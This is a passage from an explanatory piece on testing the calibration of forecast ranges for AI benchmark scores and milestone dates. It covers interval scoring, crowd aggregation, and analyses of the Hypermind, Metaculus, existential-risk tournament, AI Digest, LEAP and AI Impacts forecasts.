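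A tester should not use 0.79 or 0.73 as r in the formula, because these figures measure agreement across models, not agreement between hits. Part of that agreement arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, and Epoch AI warns that a wide span of release dates raises its correlations. A forecaster who expects steady progress has already allowed for this part, so misses come from progress that was faster or slower than expected. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from the scores, the main factor's share of the common variation fell by only 15 points, from 74.5%. Release dates therefore don't explain a good deal of the agreement, but the remainder still doesn't measure how forecast errors are related.

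Hits are also less correlated than the underlying errors. If the errors are normally distributed and correlate at about two-thirds between two benchmarks, hits on the two 80% ranges correlate at about 0.3. For benchmarks in the same year, 0.3 is therefore a plausible assumption rather than a measured value.

There is no standard remedy. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the usual test for comparing two forecasting methods has no widely accepted version for forecasts that depend on one another across places or series. The tester can at least calculate the standard error for several values of r, such as 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and see whether the conclusion holds. Adding forecasts from more years helps much more than adding benchmarks from the same year. Adding forecasters helps even less, because 400 forecasts of one score still share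 a single outcome.

### Scoring width and misses together

Forecasters can get perfect coverage by giving very wide ranges, a problem that Qin and Andriushchenko discuss in *QuantSightBench* (2026). Perfect coverage would look suspicious in a test of 80% ranges, but a forecaster can also cheat to hit 80% exactly. On ten benchmarks scored from 0% to 100%, the forecaster gives a range of 0% to 100% for eight and an absurd range, such as 0% to 0.1%, for the other two. Coverage is 80%, but none of the ranges is useful.

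The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a range from l to u and an outcome y, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y missed the range)

where α is one minus the confidence level. A hit has a distance of zero, and a lower score is better. At 80% confidence α is 0.2, so each point of distance costs ten points. At 90% confidence it costs 20.

Suppose two forecasters give 80% ranges for a benchmark score, one of 40 to 60 and the other of 20 to 80. If the outcome is 70, the narrow range gets a penalty of 20 for its width plus 10 for each of the 10 points it missed by, a total of 120. The wide range gets a penalty of 60 for its width. If the outcome is 55, both ranges contain it, and the narrow one does better because its penalty is 20 rather than 60. The narrow range also does better if the outcome is 62, because its penalty is only 40 even though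 it missed. The two ranges tie only at outcomes of 36 and 64.

With the multiplier 2/α, forecasters giving 80% ranges get the best expected score by stating their true P10 and P90. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Raising the high limit by one point always adds one point of width, but it also reduces the penalty by about ten points whenever the outcome is above the limit. If the forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance of that, the expected reduction is 2.5 points, so raising the limit is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when the chance falls to 10%. The same reasoning applies to the low limit.

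Bracher and colleagues wrote their guide for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected many teams' forecasts of US deaths and hospital admissions. An overconfident forecaster and an overcautious one can have the same total score, so they recommend dividing it into penalties for the width of the range, for outcomes below it and for outcomes above it. For AI forecasts, large penalties for outcomes above the range would mean that the forecaster had underestimated progress.

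The Hub's teams gave a median and 11 ranges for each forecast, and the weighted interval score combines them. The score is half the distance between the median and the outcome, plus α/2 times the interval score of each range, all divided by the number of ranges plus one half. If both forecasters in the example gave a median of 50 and the outcome was 70, the first would score (10 + 12) / 1.5, or 14.7, and the second (10 + 6) / 1.5, or 10.7. A forecaster who gave only the figure 50 would score 20, the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

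Averaging scores in different units needs care, because a $5 billion miss on a revenue question would outweigh every benchmark score. Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms of the limits and the outcome before scoring, so that a forecaster who is out by half gets the same penalty on a small quantity as on a large one. This works for revenue or computing power but suits benchmark percentages less well, because it treats a rise from 1% to 2% like a rise from 40% to 80%.

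Their study tested 11 AI models on 1,000 forecasting questions about quantities in the news, such as the size of a silver shortage. None of the models' 90% ranges contained 90% of the outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, at 79.1%. GPT-5.4 had slightly higher coverage than the older GPT-5.1, 75.3% against 74.6%, but GPT-5.1 had the better interval score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fairly wide ranges that still contained only 68% of the outcomes. Unlike the Norwegian cost estimators, the models tended to give wider ranges where their errors were larger.

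An interval score means little alone, because some questions are harder than others. The tester should compare forecasters on the same questions, or compare each with a simple rule, such as a range based on past yearly changes in the score. Bracher and colleagues also suggest looking at each horizon separately, since long-range forecasts tend to have larger scores and can dominate an average. Dependence between forecasts is still a problem, because one surprising model can make 20 ranges miss and so worsen 20 interval scores.

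### One person's range and a crowd's

Many published AI forecasts come from groups, and there are several ways to turn a group's answers into a single range. Suppose three people forecast a benchmark score and give 80% ranges of 20 to 40, 45 to 65, and 70 to 90.

The tester can score each person separately. If the outcome is 75, one of the three is right.

The tester can also take the median of the low limits and the median of the high limits. This gives a range of 45 to 65, so an outcome of 75 is a miss. The range is as narrow as each person's own, even though the three people disagree completely.

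In the third method, the tester averages the three people's probabilities for each possible score and reads P10 and P90 from the pooled distribution. If each person's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the pooled range is about 26 to 84, so an outcome of 75 is a hit. The interval score is 58 for the pooled range, 120 for the range of medians, and 170 on average for the three individuals.

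None of these methods is always the best calibrated. The median range can have better coverage than the individual forecasters' ranges, because some forecasters place theirs too high and others too low, but it can't correct an error that nearly all of them share. Pooling helps if the individuals are overconfident, as in the example. If they are calibrated, the pooled ranges will tend to be too wide, because pooling adds their disagreements to the uncertainty each has allowed for.

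A tester therefore has to report which kind of range produced the coverage. When Open Philanthropy, a funder of research, analysed the AI progress forecasts it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, it mainly used the site's combined forecast. The result can be good evidence of whether the combined forecast is calibrated, but still be weak evidence of whether a typical Metaculus user, or an AI researcher who states a range alone, is calibrated.

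### A test that needs no outcome

In the example with three people, no two of the ranges overlap, so at least two must miss the actual score. We therefore know before the result comes in that coverage on this question can't exceed one-third.

A survey by AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini provides real forecasts for this test. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) asked readers about 30 questions on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. About half were yes/no questions that asked for a probability. For the rest, readers gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question, at least half of these ranges will miss the answer, whatever it turns out to be.

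To find this bound, a tester sorts all the low and high limits together from lowest to highest, then goes through them in order, adding one to a count at each low limit and subtracting one after each high limit. The highest count, divided by the number of ranges, is the best coverage that any outcome could give. At least half of Carlini's respondents will miss on that question, although they said they were 90% sure.

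This is strong evidence of overconfidence on one question, and weaker evidence about the respondents in general. Calibrated people can all miss the same question if they get enough others right. If everyone had answered 15 range questions, coverage could be 50% on one and still be 90% overall if it averaged 93% on the other 14. A tester with all the responses could calculate the bound for each question. If those bounds averaged below 90%, the respondents as a group could not be calibrated on the survey, whatever happened later.

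A high bound doesn't show that the ranges are calibrated. If everyone gives a range of 40 to 60, the bound is 100%, but the outcome may be 90. A low bound can occur without overconfidence if forecasters understood the question differently, as some did with the revenue question in the 2025 survey. Two groups' ranges might then not overlap even though each group answered its own version sensibly. Before attributing a low bound to overconfidence, a tester should check whether the ranges form two clusters that match two readings of the question.

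The respondents were volunteers who read Carlini's website. They could answer as few questions as they liked, stay anonymous and withhold personal information. They probably followed AI more closely than most people, but they were not a sample of AI researchers or lab staff. Carlini promised yearly emails showing how each person's predictions were doing, which may have attracted people who care about calibration. The respondents' ranges on that one question were still too narrow.

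### What the tester can judge before the deadline

In December 2026 a tester can already partly judge some of Carlini's questions. If a yes/no question asks whether something will happen by a certain date, and it already has, the answer is yes. A running total or a record can only rise, so any range whose high limit is below the current figure is certain to miss. A range that contains the current figure is still undecided, because the figure may rise past the high limit. A tester can't judge questions about a level on a given day, such as a company's value, until that day.

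The survey's subjects include mathematical conjectures proved by AI. AI has produced so many results recently that the total depends mostly on which ones the tester counts.

| What the tester counts | Results so far |
|---|---|
| Problems that OpenAI reported as fully solved in October 2026 | About 230 |
| Problems resolved since May 2026 among the 300 that mathematicians have written about most | 95 |
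| The same 300, leaving out conjectures that turned out to be false | About 63 |
| Problems resolved in six months among the top 100 | 32 |

The first row comes from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which reports that 63% of 372 results were full solutions. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others when the paper was written, so a tester should set a date for the final count. The other rows use *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026), which includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI. About a third of the solutions are disproofs, and someone who forecast the number of conjectures "proved" could fairly object to counting them.

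Carlini's definition of an AI system matters even more. The system may use the internet, write programs and do anything else "as long as it doesn't receive human input". A literal reading would rule out every system, since someone always has to give it a problem. It makes more sense to allow the opening instruction and forbid human help after that.

On that reading, most of OpenAI's October results qualify, because the company said a single agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt (*OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, Slashdot, 2026). The cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for more than 50 years, probably qualifies too. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model proved it in July after the company told the model not to give up. The conjecture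 would probably still qualify if the question were limited to famous problems, since the mathematician Noga Alon calls it well known.

The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the solved problems, probably doesn't qualify, because the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided Claude's work on the proof. September's Navier–Stokes result is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents reached it in 88 hours, but Awan (2026, *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*) asks how much credit belongs to earlier human research. Carlini's rule allows the system to read anything, so earlier published research shouldn't matter, but help from a mathematician during the work would matter.

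Some ranges can be judged misses despite these doubts. If a reader had given a range of 0 to 5 for the number of conjectures AI would prove by the start of 2027, it would be a miss under nearly any definition of which problems count. A range of 20 to 80 could be a hit or a miss, depending on that definition and what happens before the deadline. The tester can record the clear misses now but, as with scores that companies keep private, should not calculate coverage from them alone.

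## Checking ranges for benchmark scores

People have been putting probabilities on future benchmark scores since at least 2019, and several collections of their forecasts have now resolved. One collection reports how many ranges contained the outcome. Others give only the outcome's percentile in the forecaster's distribution, which is often enough to tell a hit from a miss. If an 80% range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, an outcome at the 41st is a hit and one at the 93rd is a miss.

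### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters had to predict the record on four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. Forecasters entered a probability distribution instead of a single figure, so a tester can derive ranges from their answers.

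Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The other two tested whether a system can recognise pictures altered slightly to mislead it (adversarial CIFAR-10) and actions in short videos (Something Something v2).

For June 2022, the combined forecast for MATH was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya Cotra, 2023) reports that the forecasters had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, so this was a clear miss. The combined forecast for MMLU was 57.1%, and the actual score of about 68% was also far out in the upper tail.

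The vision forecasts were closer. The forecast of 70.4% on adversarial CIFAR-10 was somewhat too high, and the forecast of 73.0% on Something Something v2 was somewhat too low. Steinhardt described both outcomes as somewhat in the tails of the distribution, but still with noticeable probability. That could mean the 85th percentile or the 95th, so we can't tell whether an 80% range would have contained them.

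The forecasters had little history to go on, because few people had tried MATH when they started. The record was 6.9%. A reader of Steinhardt's results suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks had changed after release. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the record had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who had collected 10 or 20 such cases, as Jørgensen recommends for software projects, might still have expected about 13% on MATH but would probably have set the high limit well above 20%.

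### A platform that limited the width of ranges

Hypermind's software capped how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, complained about the cap in his notes on the MMLU question. When a forecaster wants to give a wider range than the platform allows, a miss may result from the cap. The same is true of a cost estimator whose form allows nothing wider than ±10%.

Lifland later thought there was a 40% chance that, without the cap on width, his 90% range for MMLU would have contained the outcome. His range for MATH had not reached the cap. The software made it difficult to give high MATH scores as much weight as he wanted, but he was about 90% sure that the outcome, 50.3%, would still have been above his P95.

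Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using software that accepted any distribution, with no cap. Researchers reached 50.3% in 2022, which was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast for 2026. So Hypermind's cap can't explain the MATH miss. The MMLU miss is still evidence against the platform's ranges, but it is weak evidence that the forecasters themselves were overconfident.

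### The forecasts for June 2023

A year later, the MATH outcome of 69.6% fell inside the Hypermind forecasters' fairly narrow range. On MMLU they missed badly again, as GPT-4 set a record of 86.4%, far outside their distribution. A cap on width does little to explain this miss because the forecast was centred too low. In July 2022 the median was 72.5%, and Steinhardt publicly pointed out that combining two existing methods would already give about 74.2%. The forecasters had until mid-August to revise their answers.

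In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. His review of the results, *AI forecasting two years in*, puts the MATH outcome at his 41st percentile and the MMLU outcome at his 66th. Both outcomes fall within his 80% range, and even within his 50% range. The combined forecast on Metaculus was similar, and Steinhardt judged it slightly better than his own.

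Two hits out of two are weak evidence of calibration. Someone whose 80% ranges contain only 60% of outcomes would still get two out of two 36% of the time. Steinhardt's written reasoning suggests that he also had some luck, because he forgot two things with opposite effects. Developers would train newer models on more data, which raises scores, and the next record-holder might be trained on less mathematical text than the last one, which lowers them.

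Sarma and colleagues conclude from this contest that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in general forecasting tournaments, continued to underestimate progress. The evidence that the researchers improved is weak because Steinhardt registered no forecast for the first year. He had only remarked in 2021 that the top of his range for MATH in 2025 might not have reached 50%, and he had the impression that most colleagues expected even slower progress. Steinhardt acknowledged that comparing such remarks with carefully prepared forecasts partly measures how hard people tried.

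### What happened in 2024 and 2025

Steinhardt's two reviews cover only the first two deadlines, but a tester can partly reconstruct the later results. Barnett's Metaculus question, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021), resolved at 94.8%. A record score can't fall, so if the same scores count for both forecasts, the record in June 2025 was at least 94.8%. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters predicted 52% for that date. Steinhardt was surprised at the time that they expected so much, but their forecast was too low by about 43 points or more.

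Samotsvety's forecast for 2026 was also much too low. If its P75 was about 50%, then 94.8% was far outside its 50% range and probably outside its 80% range too.

An official outcome can take a long time. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) collected forecasts of the score on several dates up to June 2025. It was due to resolve in August 2025 but was still unresolved in October.

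Metaculus pages can also make forecasters look better than they were. The pages for two questions show the last forecasts before closing, around the end of 2024, when people could already look up nearly all the results. The page for Barnett's question shows a community forecast of 95% and a result of 94.8%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, romeodean's *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025* (2024) shows a forecast of 87.6% and a result of 87.7%. Because the forecasts were made so late, these close matches are almost no evidence that forecasters could predict progress.

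A tester should take the forecast from a fixed early date. Metaculus already sets a "spot scoring time" for each of these questions, two or three days after the question opened. This was 15 December 2021 for MATH, more than three years before the deadline, and 27 March 2024 for GPQA.

Forecasts can be wrong even on the day a question closes. On QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts, elifland's *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022) closed with a community forecast of 80.6 and resolved at 69.7. The forecasters probably misjudged which published results would count or had stopped updating their answers, since an 11-point error on the closing date can hardly come from misjudging the pace of AI.

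### An earlier tournament with errors in both directions

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus that cover a wider set of benchmarks. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses their bias and accuracy. The biggest surprises included scores on text and image benchmarks, and most were far from the forecasts.

On some benchmarks, progress was faster than expected. On ImageNet, a test of classifying photographs, the middle half of the combined forecast for January 2022 ran from 86.5% to 87.6%, and the outcome was 88.3%. That is 0.7 points above the top of a range only about one point wide. On PASCAL-Context, which tests whether a system can label every part of an image, the range was 61.7% to 65.5% and the outcome was 68.9%. Both are 50% ranges, which should miss half the time, and these two misses may be among the worst in the set.

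Prieto found that outcomes below the forecasters' median were more likely to fall below P10 than between P10 and the median. If the forecasts were calibrated, only one in five of those outcomes would fall below P10, because 10% of the probability lies there and 40% lies between P10 and the median. The low limits of the 80% ranges were therefore too high, at least across the whole tournament, which also covered computing power and economic indicators.

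### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament between June and October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The subjects included AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so only some of the experts were AI specialists. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants discussed their forecasts for four months, with rewards for good arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

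By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Three of these were about benchmarks, and AI did better on all three than either superforecasters or experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had assigned the outcome a probability of 9.3% on MATH, 7.2% on MMLU and 20.1% on QuALITY, while experts had assigned 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

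An exact score has almost no probability, so these figures are most likely the chances forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly from 0% to 100% and average 50%. The superforecasters averaged 12% on the three benchmarks and the experts averaged 30%. If the three outcomes were independent, a calibrated group would have less than a 1% chance of averaging 12% or lower, and about a 12% chance of averaging 30% or lower. The actual chances are higher because all three benchmarks test language models, so the outcomes are not independent.

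On this reading, we can also count hits and misses. If superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to a MATH score at least as high as the outcome, the outcome was at about their 91st percentile, just outside an 80% range. They also missed on MMLU, where the outcome was at their 93rd percentile, but had a hit on QuALITY, where it was at their 80th. The experts had hits on all three benchmarks. With 90% ranges, which run from P5 to P95, both groups would have had three hits.

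The experts' hit on MATH is doubtful. *AI forecasting two years in* gives their P95 for 2024 as 95%, barely above the 94.8% at which Barnett's question resolved. That implies a probability of about 5%, not 21.4%, for a score of at least 94.8%, and the experts' 80% range would almost certainly have missed it. The institute may have used a lower outcome. Or 95% may be the typical expert's P95, while 21.4% is the average of all the experts' probabilities, which a minority with very high forecasts would raise. In that case, the experts' median range missed the outcome but their pooled range did not.

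The result also depends on which stage of the tournament we test. In the first stage, the superforecasters' P95 for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, because many of them had not accounted for the jump to 50.3% a few weeks earlier. They later raised it. If the outcome was 94.8%, an 80% range from the first stage would have missed by at least 39.8 points.

Despite their low figures on AI, the superforecasters were about as accurate across all 38 questions as experts answering in their own fields. Neither group's individual forecasts beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat that rule either.

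### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The survey that asked 421 people about the end of 2025 has the best data on coverage. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of them had five years or less.

Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, and on each question between 35% and 39% of them gave a valid one. An appendix to Epoch AI's analysis reports how many of these ranges contained the outcome. Across the five benchmarks, about 557 of the 684 ranges did, or 81%, which almost exactly matches the stated confidence level.

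The respondents did worse on the two questions that weren't about benchmarks. Only 58% of the ranges for AI companies' revenue contained the outcome, which was nearly twice the median forecast. Coverage was 73% for the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%. Including both questions reduces overall coverage to 77%.

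The 81% is encouraging, but it is based on only five outcomes. Coverage varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, so another five benchmarks could easily have given a different overall figure. Respondents who added a range may also have thought harder about their uncertainty than those who left it out. Because the appendix doesn't give the widths, we can't tell whether respondents gave wider ranges where they had more reason to be unsure.

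The 86% coverage for OSWorld may be slightly out of date, because the discussion in the appendix still uses the score from before Epoch AI's correction. If the 86% is also based on that score, the true coverage is probably lower. Even if it were only 70%, coverage across the five benchmarks would be about 79%.

The close match on FrontierMath overstates how accurate the forecasters were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it, so combining the two groups cancelled much of the error. A tester should separate them, because only the later respondents knew about o3's result when they made their forecasts.

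Some respondents seem to have overlooked information in the survey. They could work out from its notes that the highest possible average score on RE-Bench, the set of machine learning tasks, was about 1.82, but some predicted more. Any range entirely above 1.82 was certain to miss the actual score.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two groups on the AI research benchmarks. A good record on one-year benchmark forecasts therefore doesn't show who is right about the longer term.

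Cotra, who came third, overestimated most of the benchmark scores but predicted revenue of only about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure. For the end of 2026, Cotra has published P20, P50 and P80 figures, with 60% ranges running from P20 to P80. The range is 15 to roughly 40 hours for the length of task that METR measures, and $60 billion to $300 billion for the same three companies' annualised revenue. Testers will be able to check both ranges within weeks, though Cotra expected METR to have trouble measuring tasks near the top of the task-length range.

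### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a panel known as LEAP every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

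For most numerical questions, each panellist gives P25, P50 and P75, which provides a 50% range. These ranges are good for detecting excessive caution because a calibrated forecaster gets ten hits out of ten only about 0.1% of the time, compared with 11% for 80% ranges.

Testing the forecasts' calibration would require each expert's own answers, because the bands in the published graphs show only how much the experts' median forecasts differ. That disagreement accounts for 51% of the total variation in the forecasts, and the uncertainty within each expert's own forecast accounts for the other 49%.

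None of the panel's benchmark questions has a final outcome to test against yet, but one forecast is already certain to be too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says that the outcome will therefore be at least 33%, so any expert's range for 2026 with a P75 below 33% is already a miss.

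Part of this striking error may come from the test itself. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, or 7%, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a model that can solve a third of such problems on average will often score 12 percentage points higher or lower by chance. The problems also change over time, and the outcome is in effect the best result over several sets, because a lower score on a later set would not reduce it. Forecasters should therefore have allowed for a lucky result.

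The panel's FrontierMath forecasts run until 2030. The median expert expected a score of 75% by then, and the median member of the public expected 50%. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The full set now has 338 problems. A tester will have to decide which version the forecasts refer to before scoring them.

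### Which way the misses fell

The table lists the forecasts for which we know something about the range. "Miss, above" means the outcome was higher than the high limit. For the AI Digest survey, the last column gives the coverage of the respondents' individual ranges.

| Forecasters | Benchmark and date | Central forecast | Stated range, or place of the outcome in it | Outcome | Result for an 80% range |
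|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | Over 20% extremely unlikely | 50.3% | Miss, above |
| Hypermind | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | Far upper tail | About 68% | Miss, above |
| Hypermind | Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4% | Lower tail | Somewhat lower | Undecided |
| Hypermind | Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | Upper tail | Somewhat higher | Undecided |
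| Hypermind | MATH, June 2023 | – | Inside | 69.6% | Hit |
| Hypermind | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% (in July 2022) | Far above | 86.4% | Miss, above |
| Steinhardt | MATH, June 2023 | – | 41st percentile | 69.6% | Hit |
| Steinhardt | MMLU, June 2023 | – | 66th percentile | 86.4% | Hit |
| Tournament superforecasters | MATH, 2024 | – | 91st percentile | Above median | Miss, above |
| Tournament superforecasters | MMLU, 2024 | – | 93rd percentile | Above median | Miss, above |
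| Tournament superforecasters | QuALITY, 2024 | – | 80th percentile | Above median | Hit |
| Tournament experts | MATH, 2024 | 80% | 79th percentile | Above median | Hit, but doubtful |
| Tournament experts | MMLU, 2024 | – | 75th percentile | Above median | Hit |
| Tournament experts | QuALITY, 2024 | – | 57th percentile | Above median | Hit |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 149 ranges | 1.13 | 86.6% hits |
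| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 146 ranges | 80.9% | 87.0% hits |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 130 ranges | 82% | 70.0% hits |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 127 ranges | 72.6% | 85.8% hits |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 132 ranges | 40.7% | 76.5% hits |
| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | 50% ranges | At least 33% | Open |

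In all five clear misses by Hypermind's forecasters and the superforecasters, the actual score was above the range. These misses are weaker evidence of a tendency to underestimate AI than they appear, because all five were on MATH or MMLU and the same few advances in language models caused them. They are closer to two or three surprises than to five. The pattern is weaker on the other benchmarks. Progress was slower than expected on adversarial CIFAR-10 and SWE-bench Verified, faster on Cybench and OSWorld, and very close to the forecasts on RE-Bench and FrontierMath.

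Later forecasts generally did better. Hypermind's 80% ranges for June 2022 contained the result in at most two cases out of four, while the survey's ranges for 2025 contained it 81% of the time. But the forecasts were made by different people about different benchmarks. The survey's respondents followed AI closely and mostly expected rapid progress, which helped because progress that year was rapid. The LEAP experts made their forecasts at the end of 2025 and could learn from all the earlier surprises, yet the best published score passed their median for 2026 almost immediately.

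Several of these benchmarks are no longer much use for new tests. The MATH record has been close to the maximum since the end of 2024, so a range of 94% to 100% for next year would be almost certain to contain the outcome. MMLU was already near that point in 2023, when GPT-4 scored 86.4%, within four points of the estimated level of human experts. OpenAI has said SWE-bench Verified has lost its value. OSWorld scores from different dates are hard to compare because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and have kept revising them, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites.

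## Checking ranges for the dates of AI milestones

A forecast of a benchmark score can be checked soon after its deadline, but a forecast of a milestone's date may stay open for decades. The first date forecasts to resolve give a misleading picture because they include only the milestones that were reached soonest.

### Forecasts that are still open

Suppose a researcher gives an 80% range of 2018 to 2036 for a milestone that has not happened by December 2026. The tester knows only that the outcome is later than that, so statisticians call the forecast censored. It can no longer be an early miss, but it may still be a hit or a late miss. Similarly, the money already spent on a half-built plant sets a lower limit on its final cost. If that sum is above P90, the range has already missed, but otherwise the tester has to wait for the final cost.

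Leaving out the open forecasts distorts the coverage of the rest. Imagine a survey that produces perfectly calibrated forecasts for 100 milestones, each with a P10 two years after the survey, a P50 after ten years and a P90 after 20. A tester who counts only the milestones that have happened would get these results:

| Time since the survey | Milestones that have happened | Hits among them | Apparent coverage |
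|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 years | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 20 years | 90 | 80 | 89% |
| All have happened | 100 | 80 | 80% |

After two years the forecasters look very badly calibrated, although they made no mistake. After 20 years their ranges look a little too wide, because the ten milestones that will arrive later than their ranges have not happened yet.

The remedy is to check each limit separately, using every milestone whose date for that limit has passed. About 10% of milestones should happen before their P10 dates and about 90% before their P90 dates. A milestone that has not happened still counts in both checks.

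### What the 2016 survey asked

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the surveys of AI researchers that provide the longest record of date forecasts. In the 2016 survey, 352 researchers answered questions about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported the main results, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the median answers for every milestone.

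Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person saw only four of the 32 milestones, so between 24 and 52 people considered each one. Only about half of those answered in years, so some of the ranges rest on about a dozen people. The ends of each range are medians of these people's answers, so checking the ranges tests the calibration of the group rather than of each person in it.

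The survey called a task feasible if a leading, well-funded lab could do it within a year of deciding to try. Nobody can observe the date when that becomes true. When a lab achieves a milestone, we learn only that it was feasible by then. If no lab has achieved it, that may be because none has tried. It is therefore much easier to prove that a milestone became feasible before the forecast range began than after it ended.

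### One miss, then eight out of nine

In 2023 Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 forecasts with what had happened and found only one miss. The respondents had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2022, and it had not. He then checked a second survey, which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes as almost identical to the first, with 738 responses between 12 June and 3 August 2022. Nine of its milestones had happened, and eight of them came before their ranges began.

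These are 80% ranges, although Alexander calls them 90% confidence intervals. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* confirms that their limits were the dates for a 10% and a 90% chance.

The contrast between the two surveys is also weaker than it looks, because Alexander checked their forecasts at different ages. The 2016 forecasts were about seven years old. Nearly all their P10 dates had passed but only three of their P90 dates had, so most milestones achieved by then were bound to be hits. His table lists 11 milestones as achieved, all within their ranges. Angry Birds was a miss, which makes 11 hits out of 12, and the other 20 milestones were undecided. The 2022 forecasts were less than a year old, so nearly every milestone achieved by then was bound to be an early miss.

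A fairer count for 2022 uses all 32 milestones. If the ranges were calibrated and independent, about three milestones would happen before their P10 dates, and the chance of eight or more would be about 1%. Even this test is lenient on the respondents, because the three expected early milestones would be spread over all the years up to their P10 dates, while the eight happened almost immediately.

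Three of the eight milestones had happened before the survey began. An AI called Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019. Alexander dates the other two, grouping unfamiliar images and writing simple Python programs, to 2021. AI Impacts kept all three so the two surveys would match. The respondents put poker in 2027 and the other two in 2025.

Counting these as misses is defensible, since forecasters could answer "zero years" and were responsible for knowing the current state of AI. But these misses show that people did not know what AI could already do, which is a different fault from misjudging the future. Excluding them leaves 29 milestones and probably five early misses. Alexander does not name the one hit, but it must be among the six later milestones unless the P10 for an achieved one was zero. If the P10s were calibrated, five or more early misses in 29 would happen about 16% of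 the time, so the result is no longer strong evidence of miscalibration.

That 16% again doesn't account for how quickly the misses came. If the average milestone had a 3% chance of being reached within the first year, five or more of the 29 would be reached that soon about 0.2% of the time. But Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, with five of the six later milestones, so those misses are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

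The grading is uncertain too. In his first table, Alexander lists AI as able to make a 3D model from a short video by 2021 and to transcribe speech as well as people by 2022. In his second table, he marks both as not achieved. If the first table is right, the video milestone should also be excluded from the 2022 count, and transcription may be another early miss. If the ranges were calibrated, six or more early misses in 28 would happen about 6% of the time.

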